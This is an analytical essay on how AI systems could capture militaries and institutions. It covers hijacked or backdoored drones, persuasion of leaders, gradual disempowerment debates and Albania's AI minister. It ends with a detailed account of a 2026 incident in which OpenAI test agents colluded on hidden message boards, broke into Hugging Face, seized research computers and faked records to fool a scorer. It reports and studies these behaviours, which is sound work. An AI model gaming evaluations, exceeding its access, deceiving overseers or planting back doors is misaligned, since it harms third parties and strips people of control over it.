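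The size of the US armed forces is an obstacle to the first route. They have over 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and millions of small arms. People operate and guard this equipment, and most of it is not connected to the internet. Steckler's own company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most of today's AI-enabled drones have human pilots, and even the larger attack drones need a crew to load them onto a catapult.

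An AI might not need to overcome all 2 million troops. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, when they could stop the rest of the army from intervening. But the soldiers in those battalions were willing to follow the plotters. An AI that controlled a few hundred drones near the capital would have nobody to refuel them, and other units would have little reason to stand aside once they knew an AI was giving the orders.

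Future weapons may be harder to hijack remotely but easier to corrupt in advance. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so armies want drones that can make decisions on board. Once the link was gone, a hacker could not reach such a drone, but neither could an officer trying to recall it. If an AI had already put a back door in the software, a date, a place or an image might be enough to trigger it.

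An AI taking the second route would have to build an arsenal using automated factories or human workers it had persuaded to help. The secret robot factories Forethought describes would solve the problem of witnesses, but an AI with enough robots to build an army in secret would already need people much less. An AI that still needed people would find it easier to work through a defence company that makes weapons openly for the government. But people would then own and guard the weapons, and the AI would again face the problem of seizing them.

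Even governments find it hard to produce such weapons in large numbers. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that mass-producing autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and that those alternatives don't yet exist.

On the third route, an AI threatens, blackmails or persuades leaders until they order their forces to stand down. It could also gain control of the nuclear arsenal, or something else so dangerous that people would not risk fighting. Hacking that arsenal would be difficult, partly because the United States modernizes it so slowly that its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Persuasion requires no new weapons, and the obedience of 2 million soldiers would help the AI, because a stand-down order from the president would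 reach all of them. Forethought's story of the hacked adviser is another example of this route, since misleading the officers paralyses their army.

Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of the obstacles, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome them all. This is less reassuring if the AI can try several routes. Suppose, for illustration, that each route has five obstacles and the AI has a 60% chance of getting past each one. Each route would then work about 8% of the time. If the three routes were independent, at least one would work about 22% of the time. But they would tend to fail together, because a government that had begun to distrust its AI would probably block all three.

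### Needing AI for protection against AI

Cotra expects armies to hand over control to AI because they will have little choice. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. AI can already find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to fix them fast enough. She argues that every country's armed forces will eventually depend wholly on AI to protect them from other countries' AI-run forces. Developers are likely to train all these systems in similar ways, so both the American and the Chinese systems could be misaligned. They might then cooperate against both governments, as they do in *AI 2027*.

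Cotra also worries that a single company could pull far ahead. The leading AI companies are only a few months apart, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. Everyone else might then need the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. She suggests one law requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and another requiring them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with outsiders checking that they had done so.

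These proposals would do more to restrain an ambitious leader than to restrain a misaligned AI. Legally requiring a company to sell its strongest model to everyone would let outsiders study the model and stop the company from keeping the model's abilities secret. But if the model were misaligned and nobody noticed, the requirement would spread it to more ministries and armies. Training a model to obey the law helps only if the training works. Cotra recognises a similar difficulty with keeping several companies equally advanced, because a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

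Steckler quotes Cotra as an example of the view he rejects, and most of their disagreement is about time. He notes that some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and that the Army took from 2013 to 2025 to settle on a new fitness test. In his Carnegie paper, he sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups, including technical problems, a culture that resists change, testing, oversight and weak industry. He expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of them. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that competition could have a similar effect in peacetime, since a country may feel forced to automate once its rival has done so.

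Cotra's argument is strongest for computer networks, where attacks can happen faster than people can react and a defender can install new software quickly. It is weaker for tanks and ships, which stay in use for decades. An army could therefore come to depend on AI to protect its communications while humans still drove every vehicle. The AI could then cut off or mislead many units without being able to command them. The crews of Steckler's helicopters could still fly them, but might not know whom to believe.

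### How far the US armed forces have gone

By late 2026 the US armed forces used AI widely in offices and for planning attacks, but much less in weapons that act by themselves. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) that by August 1.7 million people were using it and had built 100,000 custom agents. In September, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper 2026) reported an official's estimate that about 500,000 people used AI nearly every day. The official also said that the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. The following day, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026) quoted the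 Pentagon's top AI officer, who said that "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong response to calls for a slowdown.

AI has also become important in choosing targets. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, about 340 a day. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI helped them combine intelligence, prioritize targets and plan the strikes. According to an official cited by Steckler, image recognition raised the number of targets that Maven, the main targeting system, could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. That is one every 17 seconds. If 100 officers shared the work around the clock, each would have just under half an hour per target, so they would have to rely on the AI's summary for much of what they knew.

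Drones remain far less independent. Steckler found that in Ukraine, where both sides make millions of unmanned systems a year, every system still needs at least one human pilot. AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, but the pilot has usually chosen the target already. The best image-recognition models that fit on small devices perform about 30% worse than laboratory versions. Even if millions of people use chatbots, the way the army fights may not change. The defence website War on the Rocks argues that without new policies, staff and infrastructure, AI adoption will stay confined to a few offices.

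The Pentagon plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command to develop robotic and autonomous forces across the services. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the command should start work in late 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described guidance issued only two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. A new headquarters doesn't by itself replace any soldiers, but the planning is moving much faster than the fitness test did.

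Some recent changes resemble steps in the AI Futures Project's story. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon's rules for developing software with AI assistance came into force in September. In the story, Agent-5 uses this kind of work to plant its back doors. In October the Pentagon announced a trial in which AI will help manage the classification of military information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Such a system would control no weapons, but if it were misaligned and people stopped checking its decisions, it could restrict who saw the evidence against it.

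The Pentagon has avoided relying on only one AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, reported that it had added both chatbots to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini. The Pentagon also showed that it could drop a supplier. In September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on a fast-tracked plan to move all classified AI work away from Anthropic. Few organisations depend on an AI so completely that they couldn't replace it in months. Replacing it would be a good way to undo the capture of a single product, though it would help less if, as Cotra fears, the new AI had similar hidden aims.

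### Whether an AI would need to control the army

An AI that had captured the people who give orders might not need any force of its own. Torges describes the limited independence of soldiers as a safety valve. They normally obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is "manifestly unlawful". This makes human soldiers difficult to use for an obvious coup, but offers little protection against lawful, seemingly sensible orders based on false information.

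In 2026, US forces acted on an AI-assisted intelligence report that claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported that the AI had made up the claim, and that it "almost started a war". US aircraft were apparently in the air before people found the mistake, according to Johnstone's summary in *The Real Danger Of AI* (2026). Biddle, in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to this real one. Steckler also wants people to concentrate on the present dangers of poorly controlled military AI, and expects many of the remedies to reduce the risk of a takeover as well.

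An AI's false claim had moved armed forces through the normal chain of command, without anyone hacking a weapon or disobeying an order. Steckler's offline equipment cannot prevent this. But the false claim was an accident, and people discovered it in time. An AI that wanted to deceive a government repeatedly would have to corrupt the other sources officials use to check its claims, or persuade the officials to stop checking.

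For an AI that depends on people, preventing anyone from ordering the army to act against it may matter more than getting the army to attack someone. Soldiers would then protect the data centres and power stations the AI needs, as part of their ordinary duties. Even a captain who would refuse to arrest members of Congress would have no reason to refuse to guard a substation. Steckler's 2 million troops would then help keep the AI in power without knowing it.

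An AI could capture a state without hard power, but it could lose control quickly. A president who learned the truth could send a few soldiers with bolt cutters to disconnect a data centre, and the AI could not stop them. Without force, it would have to keep the president from finding out, or make people so dependent on it that the president wouldn't order a shutdown, as Sable does with its cancer treatments.

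Torges draws on nuclear weapons safeguards for ways to protect armies that use a lot of AI. Governments can require proof that an order is genuine and limit how many weapons any one part of the system can reach. These measures would help if a misaligned AI forged orders or controlled some of the drones, but not if it misled the president into giving a genuine order. For that case, Torges suggests requiring a second person's approval, or letting subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. The second person would also need information from a source other than the president's AI adviser. Introducing such checks usually requires the agreement of commanders, who often resist because the checks limit their own power.

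## Losing control of institutions without any plot

In each case so far, an AI or the head of a company has wanted power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody were trying to take it.

They argue that governments, markets and culture serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and an idea spreads only if people pass it on. If a government treats its citizens badly enough, they work less, leave the country or refuse to fight for it. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, that pressure to treat people well disappears. Votes and boycotts then count for less too, because governments and companies can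 ignore them with little harm to themselves.

People could lose control of institutions even if no AI seeks power or disobeys instructions. A company that waits for people to approve each decision loses business to one that doesn't, so managers hand decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. By the end, people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and may be unable even to feed themselves. Despite the name, this could happen quickly. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports one estimate of 5 to 10 years and thinks people could pass the point of no return sooner.

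### Work, taxes and ideas

People who lose their jobs to AI can no longer strike, and without wages they lose much of their influence over what firms produce. But Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that this doesn't give AI anything. If people own the computers and factories, the income still goes to people. He expects wealth to become very concentrated, but he sees no reason why competition would push firms to let AI own property, since an AI can make money for its owner just as well as for itself.

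Kulveit replied that ownership is less secure than it looks. Investors would have to hold the right assets while the economy changed radically, and property rights last only as long as a state enforces them. He gave the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century. The king had a lot of say over the money then. Today the office still collects taxes in the king's name, but he can't decide how to spend them.

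Owners could also lose influence while growing richer. Suppose people hold 90% of all wealth and spend enough of their income that their wealth grows by only 5% a year. AI-run firms hold the other 10% and reinvest nearly everything they earn, so their wealth grows by 20% a year. After n years, the ratio of people's wealth to the firms' wealth is 9 × (1.05/1.20)^n.

| Years | People's share of all wealth | People's wealth compared with the start |
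|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 70% | 1.6 times |
| 20 | 38% | 2.7 times |
| 30 | 14% | 4.3 times |

After 30 years people are over four times as rich, but the firms can outbid them for land, electricity and anything else in short supply. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the firms in effect owning themselves. If people hold the shares and can demand dividends or dismiss the managers, the firms' wealth belongs to the people too. Davidson and Kulveit therefore disagree mostly about whether shareholders could control companies they no longer understood.

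Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI revenue to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or another resource instead of from taxing its citizens' work. A government funded by oil needs its oil fields, some engineers and an army, and can ignore most other people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public services and jobs for citizens. However, Saudis cannot vote out their rulers. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose their political voice than that they would starve. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government's independence from its taxpayers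 is not enough to end democracy.

Even the richest oil monarchy needs human soldiers and police, whereas a government with capable robots might not. Mowshowitz thinks this need for people matters more than the need for their taxes. He mentions Mitt Romney's remark that 47% of Americans paid no income tax. Those people could still vote. According to Mowshowitz, ordinary people's leverage comes from what they could do if the system failed them, such as strike, rebel or not turn up for work.

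In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post by Kulveit, a reader asked why modern economies support so many people who don't contribute to them. Another replied that workers care about relatives who can't work. That is probably a large part of the reason, but it means that pensioners and the sick are protected partly because the state still needs the workers who care about them.

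People could lose control of culture too, even though AI has no use for novels or religions. Until now, an ideology that left its followers unable to work or stay alive tended to die out with them. Davidson agrees with Kulveit and colleagues that this limit would vanish once AI did the work. But he still expects people to shape culture through what they buy, because those who chose what was good for them would visibly flourish and others would copy them. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want to buy. He claimed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

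A commenter on Davidson's post was more hopeful. They argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1% of AI-written material, their share could be almost as entertaining as the rest, and readers might prefer it.

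People could lose some influence over culture and work before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If members of those teams let the AI's values replace their own but still work faster, customers will choose their work anyway.

### How one loss leads to another

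Each of these problems seems to have a solution in another system. The state could tax AI companies and share out the money, voters could make it do so, and a culture that values people could keep voters interested. Kulveit's follow-up post calls this a shell game because each solution leaves the hard part to another system. Economists rely on the state to solve the problem and others rely on culture, but the economy, the state and culture would all depend less on people at the same time.

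People in general can lose influence over institutions even when nobody involved wants that. Suppose a large bank replaces most of its staff with AI. The former staff pay less tax, so the government depends more on taxing the bank's profits. The bank also has more money for lobbying, while they have less. When ministers propose that a human must approve every large loan, the bank can threaten to move abroad, and the government can't afford to lose it. Newspapers that have lost paying readers need the bank's advertising, so they have a reason to portray the proposal as old-fashioned.

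The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this kind of account includes only feedbacks that make things worse. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict, even though people who are losing their livelihoods usually organise. The bank's staff might strike, or vote for a party that promised to ban AI loan officers. They might do so before losing their jobs, because people act on what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden breaks instead of a smooth decline. His objection is strongest for the early years, when a strike could still close the bank, and weaker once nobody needs the protesters' work, because they then have less leverage.

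### How this differs from capture by a misaligned AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises Bales's (2024) distinction between domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people, and disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key part in determining humanity's future. A misaligned AI that captured a government would be aiming at domination. Gradual disempowerment can disenfranchise people without anyone dominating them.

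| | Capture by a misaligned AI | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes, the AI | Not necessarily |
| Is there a culprit to remove? | Yes, if people can find every copy | No |
| Who depends on whom? | The AI needs people | People need AI more and more, and AI needs them less and less |

Gradual disempowerment is harder to stop because it has no culprit. Countries have recovered democracy by removing a dictator, and people who discovered a back door planted by an AI would at least know which system to shut down. In gradual disempowerment, people could inspect every AI at the bank and find each one doing its job. If regulators closed the bank, its customers would go to a competitor that used AI in the same way.

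Noticing the problem would therefore require statistics more than detective work. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. Mowshowitz doubts that overseers would achieve much if they didn't understand the decisions and knew they could lose their jobs for slowing things down. He also asks what anyone would do if the measurements showed that people were losing influence.

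What people can bargain with depends on who needs whom. In Thompson's scenario, an AI that taxes people leaves them something so that they keep producing. In gradual disempowerment, no single AI has such a stake in people's work, and they may go hungry just because other buyers can pay more for farmland.

People could lose control well before AI could survive without them. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by the researcher known as Davidad, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be 1 to 5 years away but put extinction at 10 to 20 years, because robotics is difficult. In the years between, engineers could still stop AI by refusing to repair power lines and data centres. But they would have to act together and accept the harm a shutdown would do to everyone else.

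### When switching off AI costs too much

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such a shutdown could become almost unthinkable. AI starts with emails and administrative tasks, then supervises departments, then runs supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. Each step makes business faster, so firms need more AI to keep up, and people forget how to do the work. Eventually nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. The paper compares this to the power grid, which society could shut off only at immense cost. Armed forces would also find it hard to give up AI, because a country that removed it from its defences would be at the mercy of one that didn't.

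A simple calculation shows how this could protect a misaligned AI. Let p be the chance that an AI will take over if people leave it running, L the harm a takeover would do, and C the harm of switching the AI off. If this is the last chance to stop it and switching it off would certainly work, people should do so when

p > C/L.

If a shutdown does 1% as much harm as a takeover, a 1% suspicion is enough to justify it, but if it does 30% as much harm, officials need to be at least 30% sure. In *AI 2027*, the committee kept Agent-4 running even though stopping it would have done little harm. A few years later, even strong evidence might not have been enough to justify a shutdown. An AI that wanted to stay in place could gain a lot just by being useful.

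Hendrycks and colleagues argue this but don't measure how entangled any economy is. Their comparison with the grid also suggests a remedy. Engineers routinely disconnect parts of a grid for repairs, because it has separate sections and some spare capacity. A government could similarly keep a second supplier, an older model or a few trained people in reserve. Even if it could never give up AI altogether, it might then be able to replace any one model in months, as the Pentagon planned to do with its classified work.

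Entanglement would also complicate Hendrycks and colleagues' main proposal, in which countries deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage. If the data centres housing a rival's AI project also ran its hospitals and payments, sabotaging them would look much more like an attack on the rival's population.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister to reduce corruption in public spending. Diella appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and gave a speech saying it was "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Fortune (2025).

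The AI received no legal authority. The German broadcaster DW reported that Diella was not on the list when the president approved the new cabinet of 16. The decree instead made Prime Minister Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", so if anyone gained power over procurement, he did. People also shaped what Diella told the public. The actor who supplied its face later sued over the use of her image and voice, and DW noted that others may write the script.

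According to *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Diella would help draft the terms of government contracts, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check bidders' documents. A human expert would review its recommendations at every stage before they became official. Whoever writes the eligibility criteria can often decide which companies have a chance of winning, so Diella could have a lot of influence if the experts approved nearly everything. The plan includes a record of how the system and the experts reach each decision. Auditors could use it to count how often an expert overruled the AI, which would be a better guide to who was in charge than Diella's position in the cabinet.

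Albania also uses AI less conspicuously, in lawmaking. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes how the government uses it to translate Albanian legislation and align it with EU law, as the country must do before it can join. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, explains that Albania has long been held back by a lack of administrative capacity, and that AI tools can flag legal inconsistencies as well as translate. Parliament still passes the laws, but if the ministries lack the staff to do this work themselves, they may also lack the staff to check it thoroughly. This is closer than the virtual minister to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the government has a practical need for the AI and nobody has had to change the constitution.

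Both cases would be easy to reverse for now. Albania's officials could go back to doing the work by hand, though more slowly. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a paper by Sahoo (2026) on how this might change. In Sahoo's account, officials delegate to AI because it is faster, then lose the skills they no longer use and find further delegation increasingly hard to resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, and dependence on AI doesn't have to lead to that.

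### A misaligned AI that arrives late

Gradual disempowerment could prepare the way for a deliberate takeover. One of Kulveit's co-authors wrote in the paper's forum discussion that this possibility was a large part of why the subject interested them, though the paper has little about it. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment also raises the risk of coups.

A country might already be using AI successfully to draft contracts, schedule power stations, approve loans and brief ministers when a routine update installs a misaligned model. The new model would inherit officials' trust, which Agent-5 had to spend months winning. It wouldn't need to break into anything, and people watching for unusual access or sudden changes in authority would see neither. It could begin by approving slightly more data centres than the country needed, or by advising ministries to close the offices that could still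 do the work by hand, which would save money.

Capturing institutions would suit an AI that still depended on people, because those institutions would already be keeping it running. If people discovered the capture, they could undo it by reinstalling the old model, as long as that model could still do the work. They would have much more trouble if they had to run everything themselves.

On the other hand, a country that delegated its work piecemeal might use dozens of AIs from different suppliers. A misaligned AI that ran the loans would then control only the loans, and the AIs in other offices might expose it. That protection would fail if the AIs shared the same hidden flaw.

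### Would people really let it happen?

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would lose control in this way if developers could make AIs that reliably served the people they worked for. Before changing how a company or a country was run, its leaders could ask their AIs what would happen. If the AIs predicted that the leaders would lose all their power, the leaders would do something else. Selfishness would be enough to motivate them, even if they didn't cooperate or care about anyone else. Greenblatt does worry that some people would use AI to seize power from others.

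One co-author replied that leaders might see the danger but be unable to stop competing, and so "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Another argued that a firm whose AIs could simulate a meeting in seconds would beat one that gave people hours or weeks to decide. Greenblatt answered that leaders could let AI run everything and still ask it to warn them. Another reply was that a ministry's AI would serve the ministry rather than the minister. If asked how to keep the state under human control, it might refuse to discuss anything that could destabilise the government, because that would be illegal.

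Steven Byrnes pointed out that good advice helps only people who want it. Early in the COVID pandemic, US rules got in the way of testing. He thought the tests might well have stayed illegal if half the officials had asked an AI how to remove the obstacle and the other half had asked how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment.

Several readers wanted a concrete story in which power passes from everyone to AI, not just from most people to a few, so Davidson tried to write one. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. People who hand more to AI get ahead of their neighbours, adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and come to prefer AIs that don't warn them. In the end, anyone who wants to compete must use AIs that do a tiny amount for them and divert more than 99% of the resources to the AIs' own purposes. Davidson found this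 more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that if developers solved alignment, complete disempowerment would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

If Davidson is right, most people would still lose their influence, but to a small, identifiable group of owners and officials. That outcome would be more like the coups that Forethought describes, and limits on ownership and executive power would defend against it better than restrictions on AI in general.

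In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Tyler Cowen asked when humans had ever been in control. He also saw no reason to expect AIs to collude against people and thought they would probably keep one another in check. Mowshowitz replied that the paper never assumes collusion and instead describes competition among AIs pushing people aside. He added that checks and balances among humans have done little for monkeys.

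History offers mixed support. David Duvenaud, another co-author, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that English aristocrats had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and that absolute monarchs became figureheads. A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. On that reading, AIs would seize a few countries by force and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover. The aristocrats are a better precedent. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, noted that few people now regret the aristocrats' decline, and suggested that a peaceful loss of human power might be good too. But the people who displaced the aristocrats also needed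 food, clean air and a habitable climate, which AIs would not need.

Davidson would leave most of the work on this problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and better AI to help. Kulveit replies that by then weaker AIs will have changed the companies and governments that build the better ones, and therefore whom the better ones serve. Waiting also makes switching AI off more disruptive. Some precautions are much easier to take now than later, such as keeping a few officials who can still write a contract without AI.

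## The 2026 swarm of OpenAI agents and the capture of an AI company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Nobody had told them to do either. The incident is unusually detailed evidence of how long AI agents can misuse a company's systems before people stop them. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents were aiming for high test scores rather than power.

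On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) appeared the same day and covers one week of the incident. Hjalmar Wijk works with Cotra at METR. The three investigators worked in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they wrote.

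### From the first note to the crash

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers that limit what an agent can reach. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in a shared service that agents used to download software, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. Some agents also found ways onto the internet.

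An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the service as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed.

The crash prompted a much stronger response. On 5 July OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' access, and it soon had a fresh copy of the service running. This wiped the message board, but not on purpose, because the people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents built a new board the next day.

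The agents had used the first board for nearly eight weeks, and people had seen it twice, before a visible crash made OpenAI shut the service down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having both missed warnings and failed to act on them. The crash also drew attention to the wrong problem. Staff repaired the service and fixed the flaw that agents had exploited, but they didn't ask why so many supposedly separate agents were working together.

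Wiping the board couldn't remove the agents' tendency to use one. The main model in the attack had trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model. OpenAI had also taught its agents to cooperate through an approved tool, and it believes they came to cooperate through other channels as a result. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported the company's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

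### What the agents were after

The July test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

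Some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among these. Roughly 1,200 agents found the new board, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Within about four hours they had a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing it.

They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read the research paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got each answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. The agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

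The agents were fairly well organised. The one that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. That second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents agreed on signals for taking turns with shared resources, and some ran experiments for the group even though these were likely to ruin their own results. They also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause.

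### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, using AI that searches its security records for suspicious patterns. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by an autonomous AI system, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not yet know which AI was responsible. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff ran an openly available model on their own computers.

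| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–12 | Agents break in and spread through its systems | Doesn't know about the attack |
| 13 | Shuts out the remaining agents | Still doesn't know |
| 16 | Announces the attack | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | | Finds agents in its own research network and starts stopping the test |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI it has already revoked stolen credentials | Realises that its agents were responsible |
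| 21 | | Admits this publicly |

Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach for a week.

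Some of the agents inside OpenAI's network ran on a newer internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release. The agents found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator privileges. A monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained control of a cluster of research computers.

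Ending the agents' access took much longer than stopping the test. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages, and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July it believed it had shut down the whole family of research models behind the attack, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July. Finding this last known version took ten days, even though the company gave the problem its full attention and the agents made little effort to hide from people.

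Hugging Face closed the flaws the agents had used, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, but most of the attacking agents had already stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but they don't know what it was. There is no evidence that anyone at either company deliberately ended the main part of the attack.

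### What the investigators could not establish

The outside investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the agents' takeover of the research cluster. OpenAI has not explained why the late-May warning went no further, though it says it is still reviewing its response.

The investigators nearly missed most of what happened, because OpenAI at first gave them records that covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. They discovered the gap by picking messages at random and trying to find the agents that had written them. They learned about the largest projects only on their third visit, after OpenAI had provided fuller records.

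The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but doubted they would have noticed if it had. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

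The agents made these fakes to deceive the automated scorer and hardly seemed to think about people. Across some 1,200 transcripts, the investigators found only about half a dozen cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none of those agents did. Agents that were trying to deceive people would probably have been much harder to investigate.

### Cotra's path from a hacked company to a takeover

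A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents running inside an organisation for their own ends without its knowledge or permission. The July agents were not a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them and given each one a task and a limited computing budget. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra described how a later group might get around those limits and eventually take over.

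| Step | What happened in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A rogue deployment persists inside an AI company | Agents used unauthorised message boards for weeks and briefly controlled a research cluster | Misuse shown; a lasting deployment forecast |
| It draws in newer models | A newer model used what earlier agents had left behind | Inheritance shown; deliberate recruitment conjectured |
| It comes to control AI development | Investigators depended on AI to examine AI | Dependence shown; control conjectured |
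| It gains hard power through customers | Nothing comparable | Conjectured |

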